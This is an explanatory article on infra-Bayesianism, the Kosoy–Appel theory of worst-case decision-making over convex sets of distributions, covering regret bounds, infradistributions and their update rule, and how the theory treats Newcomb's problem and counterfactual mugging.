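# Infra-Bayesianism as the mathematical foundation of infra-Bayesian physicalism

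## What problem was infra-Bayesianism built to solve, and how far has it solved it?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, began publishing it as a series of forum posts in August 2020. Kosoy is a mathematician who studies AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A Bayesian agent's hypothesis is a single probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a set of distributions, and their agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

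In 2021 the two authors built a second theory on infra-Bayesianism, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes agents that regard themselves as part of the physical universe. Daniel Filan began the 2022 podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, on AXRP, by asking Kosoy to go over the basics of infra-Bayesianism.

The 2020 posts are hard to read. Diffractor and Vanessa have since added a note to the opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, saying that the notation is obsolete and directing newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The 2020 posts are still the only source for some of the results.

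### Bayesian learners and the worlds they leave out

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act, observe what happens and collect reward. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. Put a policy into an environment and the pair determines a probability for every possible history, hence an expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[U]$. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which is a list of environments $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ with weights $\zeta_1, \zeta_2, \dots$ that sum to 1, and it chooses the policy

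$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i \zeta_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}^\pi[U].$$

Observations then move weight towards the environments that predicted them well.

If the true environment is on the list, learning theorists call the problem realizable, and the mathematics is reassuring. The agent's predictions converge to what actually happens. Unless some early mistake can do permanent damage, its regret also becomes negligible over a long enough life. (Regret is the reward an agent loses by not having known the true environment from the start.)

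An agent in the real world is not in this position, because it has to compute with its hypotheses. Each hypothesis must therefore be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent and much else. In an earlier interview on AXRP, Kosoy also argued from self-reference that an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of her series, points out that no agent can put every possible environment into its prior. The true environment is therefore missing from the agent's prior, which makes the setting non-realizable.

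An agent can do well in every environment on a long list and still do badly in one that isn't on it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post from February 2023, shows this with a small example. Suppose the list contains only bandits, which are environments where each observation depends only on the current action, and one of two actions always has a higher loss than the other. Consider a policy that takes the higher-loss action as long as the observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the other action when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern almost certainly breaks soon, so the policy has very low regret across the whole list. In an environment where the observations always alternate, it incurs the higher loss forever. Adding such environments to the list doesn't solve the problem, because a similar policy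 can be built around another sequence, such as one that marks the square-free numbers.

The post acknowledges that the example is contrived. It also considers whether the single best policy for a given prior might be safer, and shows that this can fail too. In its second example, an agent's observations include a repeating message in Morse code that promises a large reward if the agent keeps taking the costly action a while longer. The promise is false, and another follows. If the prior favours hypotheses in which such messages are true, the agent keeps complying for a sizeable part of its life. That prior is also contrived. The two examples show that the classical theorems give no protection when the true environment is not on the list of hypotheses, but they don't show that ordinary learners usually fail in such cases.

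### A hypothesis about half of the bits

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to give up on learning the true environment and to learn properties of it. Their example is a world that emits an endless string of bits $x_1 x_2 x_3 \dots$, and the property is "every other bit is a 0". Take the even-numbered bits as the ones that are always 0. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions that respect the property:

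$$H = \{\mu : \mu(x_{2k} = 0) = 1 \text{ for every } k\}.$$

The members of $H$ have little else in common. In one, each odd bit is a fair coin flip. In another, every odd bit is 1. In a third, the odd bits record which computer programs eventually halt, a sequence that no algorithm can compute. $H$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ both give probability 1 to $x_{2k} = 0$, then so does $\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\nu$, since $\lambda \cdot 1 + (1-\lambda)\cdot 1 = 1$. $H$ is also closed, so no sequence of members converges to a distribution outside it.

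With only two bits, we can draw the set. The second bit is 0, and the first is 1 with probability $q$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The hypothesis is the line segment joining "certainly 00" to "certainly 10".

Putting a Bayesian prior over the segment would not help, because averaging over the set yields a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Kosoy argued on AXRP that Bayesian agents hold a dogma, since all their hypotheses have low computational complexity and they therefore wrongly assign probability 1 to the world having low complexity. With a convex set, a hypothesis can describe one aspect of the world as simple and allow the rest to be arbitrarily complex.

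Bayesian methods can succeed on this example, though. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian predictor that includes every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that a normalised version learns to predict the regular bits inside an otherwise patternless string, while the unnormalised version can fail. The case for convex sets therefore depends less on bit strings than on agents that act, and on hypotheses that an agent could compute with.

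### Murphy and the worst case

Inside the set $H$ the agent has no probabilities to go on. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. An expected utility needs a single distribution, so the agent needs some rule for getting from a set to a decision, and Kosoy and Appel use the worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in H} \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[U].$$

They call whatever picks the minimum "Murphy". *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes this opponent, outside actual games, as only a mathematical way to represent caution about the part of the uncertainty that one cannot quantify.

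Suppose the agent in the two-bit world can choose between two bets. One pays \$1 if the second bit is 0, and the other pays \$3 if the first bit is 0. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over $q$ values the \$3 bet at \$1.50 and takes it. An agent using the worst-case rule values that bet at nothing, because $q$ might be 1, and takes the other bet, which is certain to pay \$1. If the first bit turns out to be 0, this agent gets \$2 less than the Bayesian.

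People often show the same caution. Kosoy illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a \$100 bet on the second urn below the same bet on the first, whether the bet is on red or black. No prior can produce this pattern, because the values of the red and black bets on one urn must add up to \$100, so they can't both be below \$50. But if the probability of red in the second urn can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case rule values each bet on that urn at \$40, compared with \$50 for the first urn.

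The obvious worry is that an agent which always plans for the worst will be paralysed, since something terrible is always possible. But the agent takes the worst case only within a hypothesis. It still has a prior, now over sets $H_1, H_2, \dots$, and it maximises

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\mu \in H_i} \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[U].$$

A hypothesis that predicts disaster whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it does not affect the choice. And if the odd bits do follow a pattern that is in the prior, the agent can learn that too and benefit from it. The worry still partly applies within a single set. If $H_i$ is so wide that it includes a catastrophe that makes all policies equally bad, the agent cannot use that hypothesis to choose between them. Much therefore depends on which sets go into the prior, which the worst-case rule does not determine.

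Little in this part of the theory was new in 2020. In the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced closed convex sets of distributions as a model of belief, which he called credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preference. Kosoy says she knew this literature only vaguely when she started. She considers the link to reinforcement learning the main novelty. She and Appel also generalised the sets themselves, because an agent that simply updates every distribution in a credal set can end up acting against its own earlier plan. The theory is also claimed to handle environments that predict the agent, as in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy treats these as a special case of non-realizability, since an agent cannot fully model something that is modelling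 it.

### The guarantee, and how much of it is proved

The theory is meant to deliver a promise of this kind: whichever properties in the agent's prior the true environment has, the agent ends up doing at least as well as the most useful of them would let it secure. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the precise version for an agent that makes $T$ decisions in a row. A model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. The model is true if nature always draws the outcome from some distribution in that set, though nature may switch between distributions as it pleases and may react to what the agent has done. The model's value is the best reward per round that it lets the agent count on,

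$$V_M = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r],$$

and regret is $T \cdot V_M$ minus the total reward the agent can expect to collect. Several models can be true at once. A learner with low regret on all of them earns, on average, about the highest $V_M$ among the true ones or better.

This standard is modest, since a learner can meet it and still miss any reward available above the guaranteed minimum. The usual standard for adversarial problems compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject it because an earlier theorem shows that, in some environments of this type, regret against that choice must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

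In early 2023, the provable guarantees were "pretty weak", according to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical companion to the same author's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. The author still thought it plausible that the theory brought the question closer to an answer. Kosoy thought the most interesting bound at that point came from Tian and colleagues, who had been studying games between several learners.

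Kosoy's master's thesis of May 2024, which she announced as *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, added hypotheses with continuous parameters. One of its examples is a city that sets its traffic lights anew each day. The expected number of trips on one road is an unknown constant. Residents elsewhere go to the beach or the cinema, and the expected total of those trips is constant too, but the split between the two destinations shifts with the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. The hypothesis covers the two constants and leaves the split to Murphy. For problems with this linear structure, Kosoy proved that regret after $N$ rounds is at most

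$$\tilde{O}\left(R\, S^{-1} D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome, $C$ the range of the reward and $R$ a measure of the size of the parameters. $S$ measures the angle at which the solutions of those equations cut through the set of possible outcomes, and the bound gets worse as the cut approaches a graze. The number of available actions does not appear, so it can be infinite. Because regret grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, a hundred times as many rounds reduce the shortfall per round about tenfold.

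Simple hypotheses stated as inequalities rather than equations, such as "this action yields an average reward of at least 0.7", often turned out to have poor regret bounds. This gap matters because the theory is about guaranteed minimums.

*Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which Appel and Kosoy first posted on the forum in April 2025, moves from one family of problems to a general criterion for when regret can grow more slowly than $T$ by a power. A good learner should choose actions that either earn well or expose errors in its current predictions. The paper defines a coefficient that measures the regret the learner can still incur under models that its observations would not distinguish from its predictions at a resolution $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the learner's estimation errors grow more slowly than $T$, then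 regret grows no faster than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

Set-valued models make the estimation harder than it is for a Bayesian. Suppose a true model sets a lower bound of 0.7 on an action's payoff, the action actually pays 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is always consistent with the model but always too high. The estimator works like a betting market in which each model is represented by a bettor against the learner's predictions, with an additional pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the learner expects too much.

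With these tools they cut the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space in the linear problem from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. They also covered episodic reinforcement learning, improving on a bound by Tian and colleagues that grows as $T^{2/3}$. Their regret after $T$ episodes is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A T})$, where $S$ is now the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. They gave no algorithm fast enough to run for either problem, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret in the episodic case.

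*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a partial answer for bandits, a polynomial-time learner with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ regret, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The result applies when the set of actions and the set of outcomes are both balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of outcomes it considers feasible, plays the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls outside it. In a first version, it repeats each action for a fixed block of $n$ rounds. Few blocks lead to an enlargement, and each of those adds at most about $n$ to the regret. There are at most $T/n$ other blocks, and each adds about $\sqrt{n}$. The best choice of $n$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6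 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, found that ending a block as soon as the evidence suffices improves this to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Small changes to the set-up make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for it is known. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, an ordinary case in which the shape is formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the best action is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, but learning is hard.

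The theory has moved from forum posts into the academic literature. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the bandit work in 2025, and the Conference on Learning Theory accepted Appel and Kosoy's paper the same year. In 2026 the conference published Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), which extends the idea to prediction. Each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels, and the learner must predict one of them.

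In both the bandit and episode results, the same constraints apply anew in each round or episode, so a bad choice reduces the agent's reward only in that round or episode. An agent that lives a single life in a single world can make mistakes it never recovers from, most obviously ones that kill it. Classical learning theory has no good account of what to do about such traps, and infra-Bayesianism does not try to provide one.

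## What is an infradistribution, and how is it updated?

The bandit and episodic results use convex sets of probability distributions, and Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses only these for simplicity. Such sets are enough for an agent that picks a whole policy at the start and never reconsiders it. An agent that chooses what to do after observing something also needs a rule for updating its beliefs, and Kosoy and Appel could not find a good one for these sets. Their solution, the infradistribution, replaces each distribution in the set with a measure and a number.

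### Two environments and a coin

In their opening post, Appel and Kosoy illustrate the difficulty with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". COPY gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 when the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. When the coin lands heads, it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, so it ranks policies by their worst case.

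| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, it remains as uncertain between them as before, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails", as it had planned to say.

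A small change to the payoffs turns this tie into a reversal. Suppose REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 for "heads" when the coin lands heads. "Tails" on every toss is still the best plan, with a worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for matching the coin. But once the coin has landed heads, separate updating gives "heads" a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" 0. The agent therefore switches to "heads", even though its original plan already accounted for the coin landing heads.

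The agent can avoid this by keeping track of the reward it expected from the branch that didn't happen. With the original payoffs, if the agent would have said "tails" on tails, that branch was worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ in COPY and $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts to half the reward on heads gives "heads" a total of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" gets 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as in the table, so the agent says "tails".

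If the agent would have said "heads" on tails, the tails branch contributes 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" when the coin lands heads then totals 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" totals 0 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so "heads" is now the better answer. The best answer when the coin lands heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said if it had landed tails.

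An agent that is uncertain over a set of distributions can't in general satisfy both of the principles economists call dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to rank its remaining options after an observation as it ranked them in advance, while consequentialism requires it to ignore branches that can no longer happen. Kosoy and Appel keep dynamic consistency. The best argument for their choice comes from learning theory. A regret bound compares an agent's results with what it could have secured from the start, so an algorithm designed to meet the bound should keep the preferences it had at the start. The argument is weaker for an agent with reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning.

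### A measure and a number

Updating each distribution separately also discards information about how well each one predicted the observation. Suppose distribution $A$ gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution $B$ gave it 0.01. Conditioning turns each into a new distribution with total probability 1, which erases this fifty-fold difference.

Without the rescaling, $A$ becomes a measure of total mass 0.5 and $B$ a measure of total mass 0.01. This change alone makes things worse, because the factor of 0.01 shrinks every payoff under $B$, so Murphy will nearly always choose $B$, the distribution that the evidence counts against. $B$ only seems so bad because 99% of its probability was on other branches, and the calculation has dropped the reward the agent would have earned there. The update must also keep that reward.

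Hence the pair $(m, b)$, which Kosoy and Appel call an a-measure, short for "affine measure". Here $m$ is a non-negative measure and $b \ge 0$ is a guaranteed amount of utility. Let $X$ be a finite set of outcomes and let $f$ assign each outcome a payoff between 0 and 1. The pair gives $f$ the value $m(f) + b$, where $m(f) = \sum_x m(x) f(x)$. In the coin example, if the agent says "tails" on tails, observing heads leaves COPY with mass 0.5 and $b = 0.5$, and REVERSE HEADS with mass 0.5 and $b = 0.25$. A set $B$ of such pairs has the expectation

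$$\mathbb{E}_B(f) = \min_{(m,b)\in B} \big(m(f) + b\big).$$

Different sets can have the same expectation for every $f$, and then no decision could ever depend on which of them the agent holds. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore wanted one standard set for each pattern of expectations. They get it by adding every pair that leaves all the expectations unchanged, which leads to three conditions:

- **Closure.** Adding a limit point can't push the minimum below values that the set already approaches.
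- **Convexity.** The value of a mixture is an average of its members' values, so it is never below the lowest of them.
- **Upper completion.** The set contains every pair that one can reach from a member by a change that lowers the value of no payoff function. Murphy would never need the new pair.

Upper completion introduces negative numbers. A pair that puts mass 1 on a single outcome $x$ and has $b = 0$ has value $f(x)$. Removing 0.3 of the mass and adding 0.3 to $b$ changes the value to $0.7 f(x) + 0.3$, which is at least $f(x)$ because no payoff exceeds 1, so the new pair belongs in the set. The change itself, $-0.3$ of mass and $+0.3$ of utility, is not an a-measure, since its measure is negative. Kosoy and Appel call it an sa-measure, for "signed affine measure". An sa-measure can have negative mass in places, as long as $b$ is at least as large as the total negative mass. They liken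 this to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results. Later in the sequence they allowed $f$ to be any bounded function. Raising $b$ is then the only change that never lowers the value for any $f$, so the signed measures are no longer needed.

The remaining main condition, normalisation, plays the role of the rule that probabilities sum to 1:

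$$\mathbb{E}_B(0) = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_B(1) = 1.$$

The agent's worst-case expected payoff must be 0 if every outcome pays 0, and 1 if every outcome pays 1. If a set satisfies the other conditions but not this one, one can repair it by subtracting $\mathbb{E}_B(0)$ from every $b$ and then dividing both parts of each pair by $\mathbb{E}_B(1) - \mathbb{E}_B(0)$. This fails only when the two expectations are equal, in which case the payoffs make no difference to the worst-case expected value.

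An infradistribution is a non-empty set that meets all these conditions and two technical ones: the pairs that determine the minimum must have no negative mass, and the expectation must vary continuously with $f$. Pairing each distribution in an ordinary credal set with $b = 0$ and completing the resulting set upwards gives an infradistribution.

### The same object as a rule for valuing bets

An infradistribution also has a description that doesn't mention sets. Write $h(f)$ for $\mathbb{E}_B(f)$, and treat $h$ as a function that takes a table of payoffs and returns a value. Kosoy and Appel's duality theorem states that infradistributions correspond one to one with functions $h$ that have these properties, together with the technical requirement of continuity:

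$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{monotone:} && f \ge f' \ \Rightarrow\ h(f) \ge h(f'),\\
&\text{concave:} && h(pf + (1-p)f') \ge p\,h(f) + (1-p)\,h(f') \ \text{ for } 0 \le p \le 1,\\
&\text{normalised:} && h(0) = 0,\quad h(1) = 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

Going from the set to the function is straightforward. Each pair $(m, b)$ gives a linear function of $f$ plus a constant, and a minimum of such functions is always concave. In the other direction, one collects every pair whose value is nowhere below $h$:

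$$B = \{(m, b) : m(f) + b \ge h(f) \text{ for every } f\}.$$

A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines, or in higher dimensions the flat surfaces, that lie above it. The pairs in $B$ represent these lines or surfaces, so taking their minimum recovers $h$. Mathematicians call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality.

A single probability distribution is the case where $h$ is linear, so that the concavity condition holds with equality. A linear $h$ cannot value a hedge above the average value of the bets it combines. In the second Ellsberg urn, where the \$100 bets on red and on black are worth \$40 each, a linear $h$ would have to value a combination of half of each bet at \$40, even though it pays \$50 for certain.

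The theorem makes the rest of the theory easier to develop, because Kosoy and Appel can take an operation from probability theory, write it down for $h$ in one line, and then work out what it does to the set. They regard the basic theorems about these sets as fairly elementary and probably known in convex analysis. The mathematician Shige Peng had also already written a book on nonlinear expectations, the general kind that includes $h$. But Kosoy and Appel had not found anyone else using the extra number $b$ to get a dynamically consistent update.

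### The update rule

Suppose the agent learns that the outcome lies in an event $E$. It wants to value payoffs $f$ on $E$, but $h$ can only value payoffs defined on all of $X$. So the agent has to supply a function $g$, which gives its utility at each outcome outside $E$. Write $f \star g$ for the payoff that equals $f$ on $E$ and $g$ everywhere else. The updated expectation is

$$(h \mid^g E)(f) = \frac{h(f \star g) - h(0 \star g)}{h(1 \star g) - h(0 \star g)}.$$

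Before the observation, the agent gave the value $h(f \star g)$ to the plan of getting $f$ on $E$ and $g$ elsewhere. The update rule subtracts a constant from this value and divides the result by a positive constant. Neither step changes which $f$ ranks higher, so the update is dynamically consistent.

For a single distribution $\mu$, the contribution of $g$ is the same in every term and cancels. That leaves

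$$\frac{\sum_{x\in E}\mu(x) f(x)}{\mu(E)},$$

the ordinary conditional expectation, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With a set, $g$ does not cancel, because the choice of $f$ can change which pair is the worst.

In the coin example, let $f_C$ and $f_R$ be the rewards on heads in COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and let $g$ come from saying "tails" on tails. Then

$$h(f \star g) = \min\left(\tfrac12 f_C + \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12 f_R + \tfrac14\right).$$

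Setting both rewards to 0 gives $\tfrac14$, and setting both to 1 gives $\tfrac34$, so the updated expectation is $\min(f_C + \tfrac12,\ f_R)$. "Heads" gets $\min(1.5, 0) = 0$ and "tails" gets $\min(0.5, 1) = 0.5$. If $g$ comes from saying "heads" on tails, the result is $\min(f_C,\ f_R + \tfrac12)$, and the two values swap. The agent started with two ordinary distributions, but the update adds a bonus of $\tfrac12$ to one of them. No set of ordinary distributions behaves like this, because such a set never adds a bonus to one member alone.

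The choice of $g$ also determines how the agent treats distributions that predicted the observation badly. Take $A$ and $B$ again, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01 for the observation, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the average payoffs that they predict given the observation. If the agent sets $g = 0$, so that every other branch is worthless, the updated expectation is

$$\min(50 f_A,\ f_B).$$

$B$ decides the value unless $f_A$ is less than a fiftieth of $f_B$. If the agent sets $g = 1$, so that every other branch is as good as possible, the result is

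$$\min(f_A,\ 0.02 f_B + 0.98),$$

and now $B$ has no effect unless $f_A$ is above 0.98. Setting $g = 0$ looks like the natural way to ignore what happens elsewhere, and it gives formulas closest to ordinary probability theory. But $g = 1$ is the choice that favours the distributions the evidence supports.

An agent may have a prior over several infradistributions $h_1, h_2, \dots$ with weights $\zeta_1, \zeta_2, \dots$. It can update each hypothesis separately, multiply its weight by the denominator of the update rule, $h_i(1 \star g) - h_i(0 \star g)$, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. For ordinary distributions, the denominator is the probability of the observation, so the reweighting is again Bayes' rule. In general, the denominator is the amount by which the agent's worst-case expected utility rises when its utility inside $E$ goes from 0 to 1. This amount can depend on $g$. With $A$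 and $B$ in one set, it is 0.01 for $g = 0$ and 0.5 for $g = 1$, for the same observation. A hypothesis gets a weight of 0 if nothing the agent does after the observation can improve its worst case under that hypothesis.

The rule extends to noisy observations. The agent replaces the event with a likelihood $L(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the combined payoff becomes $L f + (1 - L) g$.

Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent must know its utility on the branches that did not happen before it can update, and that utility usually depends on its own policy. Two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same observations can therefore end up with different beliefs because their utility functions differ.

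### The finite form used in 2021

For infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel switched from utilities to losses and used a simpler kind of set. A contribution on a finite set $X$ is a non-negative measure $\theta$ with total mass at most 1. A homogenous ultradistribution $\Theta$ is a closed convex set of contributions that satisfies two further conditions. If it contains $\theta$, it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than $\theta$, and at least one of its members has total mass exactly 1. The agent evaluates a loss function $\ell$ by the greatest expected loss,

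$$\Theta(\ell) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_x \theta(x)\,\ell(x),$$

and looks for the policy that makes this as small as possible.

These sets are a special class of infradistributions in different notation. Take the infradistributions whose minimum depends only on pairs where the mass of $m$ and the number $b$ add up to 1. Kosoy and Appel had introduced them later in the earlier sequence under the name "cohomogenous infradistributions". If the loss is $\ell = 1 - f$, then for each such pair

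$$1 - \big(m(f) + b\big) = m(1) - m(f) = m(\ell).$$

The lowest utility thus becomes the highest loss, and $b$ no longer has to be specified separately because it equals the mass missing from $m$. For example, a contribution with mass 0.02 corresponds to a pair with $b = 0.98$, as in the update of $A$ and $B$ with $g = 1$. The missing mass of 0.98 counts as zero loss, the best possible result.

Requiring each set to contain everything below its members replaces upper completion, since a smaller contribution never increases the greatest loss. Requiring some member to have mass 1 replaces normalisation. The simpler form cannot represent the result of every update. In the coin example, the updated expectation $\min(f_C + \tfrac12,\ f_R)$ depends on a pair with mass 1 and $b = \tfrac12$, which add up to 1.5, so no set of contributions can represent it. Updates with $g = 1$ always give a result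 that the simpler form can represent.

Three operations on these sets recur in the physicalist theory.

The pushforward carries a belief about $X$ through a function $s : X \to Y$ to a belief about $Y$. For each contribution it adds up the mass of all the points that $s$ sends to the same place:

$$(s_*\theta)(y) = \sum_{x\,:\,s(x) = y} \theta(x).$$

In the two-bit world where the second bit is 0 and the first is unknown, if $s$ picks out the second bit, the pushforward is certainty that the bit is 0. If $s$ picks out the first bit, the pushforward allows every distribution over 0 and 1.

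That last belief is an example of total uncertainty, written $\top$. For a subset $A$ of $X$, $\top_A$ contains every contribution that puts all its mass inside $A$, and the expected loss under $\top_A$ is the largest loss in $A$. Intersecting a belief with $\top_A$ has the same effect as learning $A$ with $g = 1$ and not rescaling afterwards. For a fair die and the event "six", the intersection contains the contributions that put a mass of at most $\tfrac16$ on six and none elsewhere. The missing $\tfrac56$ again counts as zero loss.

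The semidirect product $\Theta \ltimes \Xi$ builds a joint belief in two stages. $\Theta$ is a belief about $x$, and $\Xi$ assigns to each $x$ a belief about $y$. Murphy chooses a contribution from $\Theta$ and then, separately for each $x$, a contribution from $\Xi(x)$. The expected loss is

$$(\Theta \ltimes \Xi)(\ell) = \Theta\big(x \mapsto \Xi(x)(\ell(x, \cdot))\big).$$

Suppose $x$ is a fair coin and the agent is totally uncertain about a second coin $y$, whatever $x$ turns out to be. The agent loses 1 if the coins match. Murphy can make $y$ match $x$ every time, so the expected loss is 1. If the uncertain coin comes first, Murphy must choose its result before the fair toss, so the expected loss is $\tfrac12$. With ordinary probabilities, the order of two independent coins would make no difference.

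## How does the 2020 theory handle Newcomb-like problems?

Murphy picks the worst case after the agent has chosen a policy, so that choice can affect which environment the agent faces, even if no signal passes between the two. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy saw this as a way to describe worlds that contain a predictor of the agent. Kosoy went further on AXRP (2021) and said that the theory solves essentially all decision-theory paradoxes of this kind.

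### A predictor that has already acted

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega, a predictor, put the million in the opaque box beforehand if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), the predictor is right 99% of the time, so agents who take one box receive \$990,000 on average and agents who take both receive \$11,000. But the contents are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes pays \$1,000 more. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the contents and recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes and recommends taking both.

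An ordinary environment reacts only to actions the agent has already taken, but the contents of the opaque box depend on what the agent will do. In this one case, we can get around the difficulty by writing an environment in which taking one box yields \$1,000,000 and taking two yields \$1,000, as if the choice filled the box.

This shortcut doesn't work for counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays the agent \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After tails, the history contains only the coin flip, but the payment depends on what the agent would have done after heads, so the environment needs the agent's whole policy as an input.

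Kosoy and Appel therefore describe a hypothesis by a belief function $\Theta$, which takes a policy $\pi$ and returns an infradistribution $\Theta(\pi)$ over the histories that $\pi$ can produce. They also preferred belief functions to sets of environments because different sets can be impossible to tell apart. For example, if a set contains one environment that always shows 0 and another that always shows 1, adding a third that copies the agent's action makes no detectable difference, because for each policy it behaves exactly like one of the first two.

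### The Nirvana trick

The 2020 theory encodes Newcomb's problem with a separate environment for each policy that Omega might predict, and each environment fixes that prediction. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it goes to Nirvana, an imagined outcome of infinite reward.

| Policy | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana | \$1,000,000 |
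| Take two boxes | Nirvana | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Murphy avoids Nirvana, so the prediction always matches the policy and the agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the worst-case rule would make the agent take both boxes. A mismatch would pay \$0 for one box and \$1,001,000 for two, so the worst case would be \$0 for one box and \$1,000 for two.

The same method handles counterfactual mugging. An agent that pays on heads, as Omega predicts, averages $\tfrac12(-100) + \tfrac12(10{,}000) = 4{,}950$ dollars. One that refuses, as Omega predicts, gets nothing. If Omega is wrong about either agent, the agent contradicts the prediction whenever the coin lands heads, so Murphy has to predict correctly. The agent should therefore pay, and it still pays after seeing heads because its update keeps the value of the tails branch in the number $b$. Evidential decision theory refuses after seeing heads because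 it has discarded that branch.

The policies here are all deterministic, because a policy that chose at random would contradict any fixed prediction with some probability and so would always have a chance of infinite reward. An agent can still randomise by using a random number generator in its environment, but it has no guarantee that the generator is unbiased or hidden from Omega.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal belief functions

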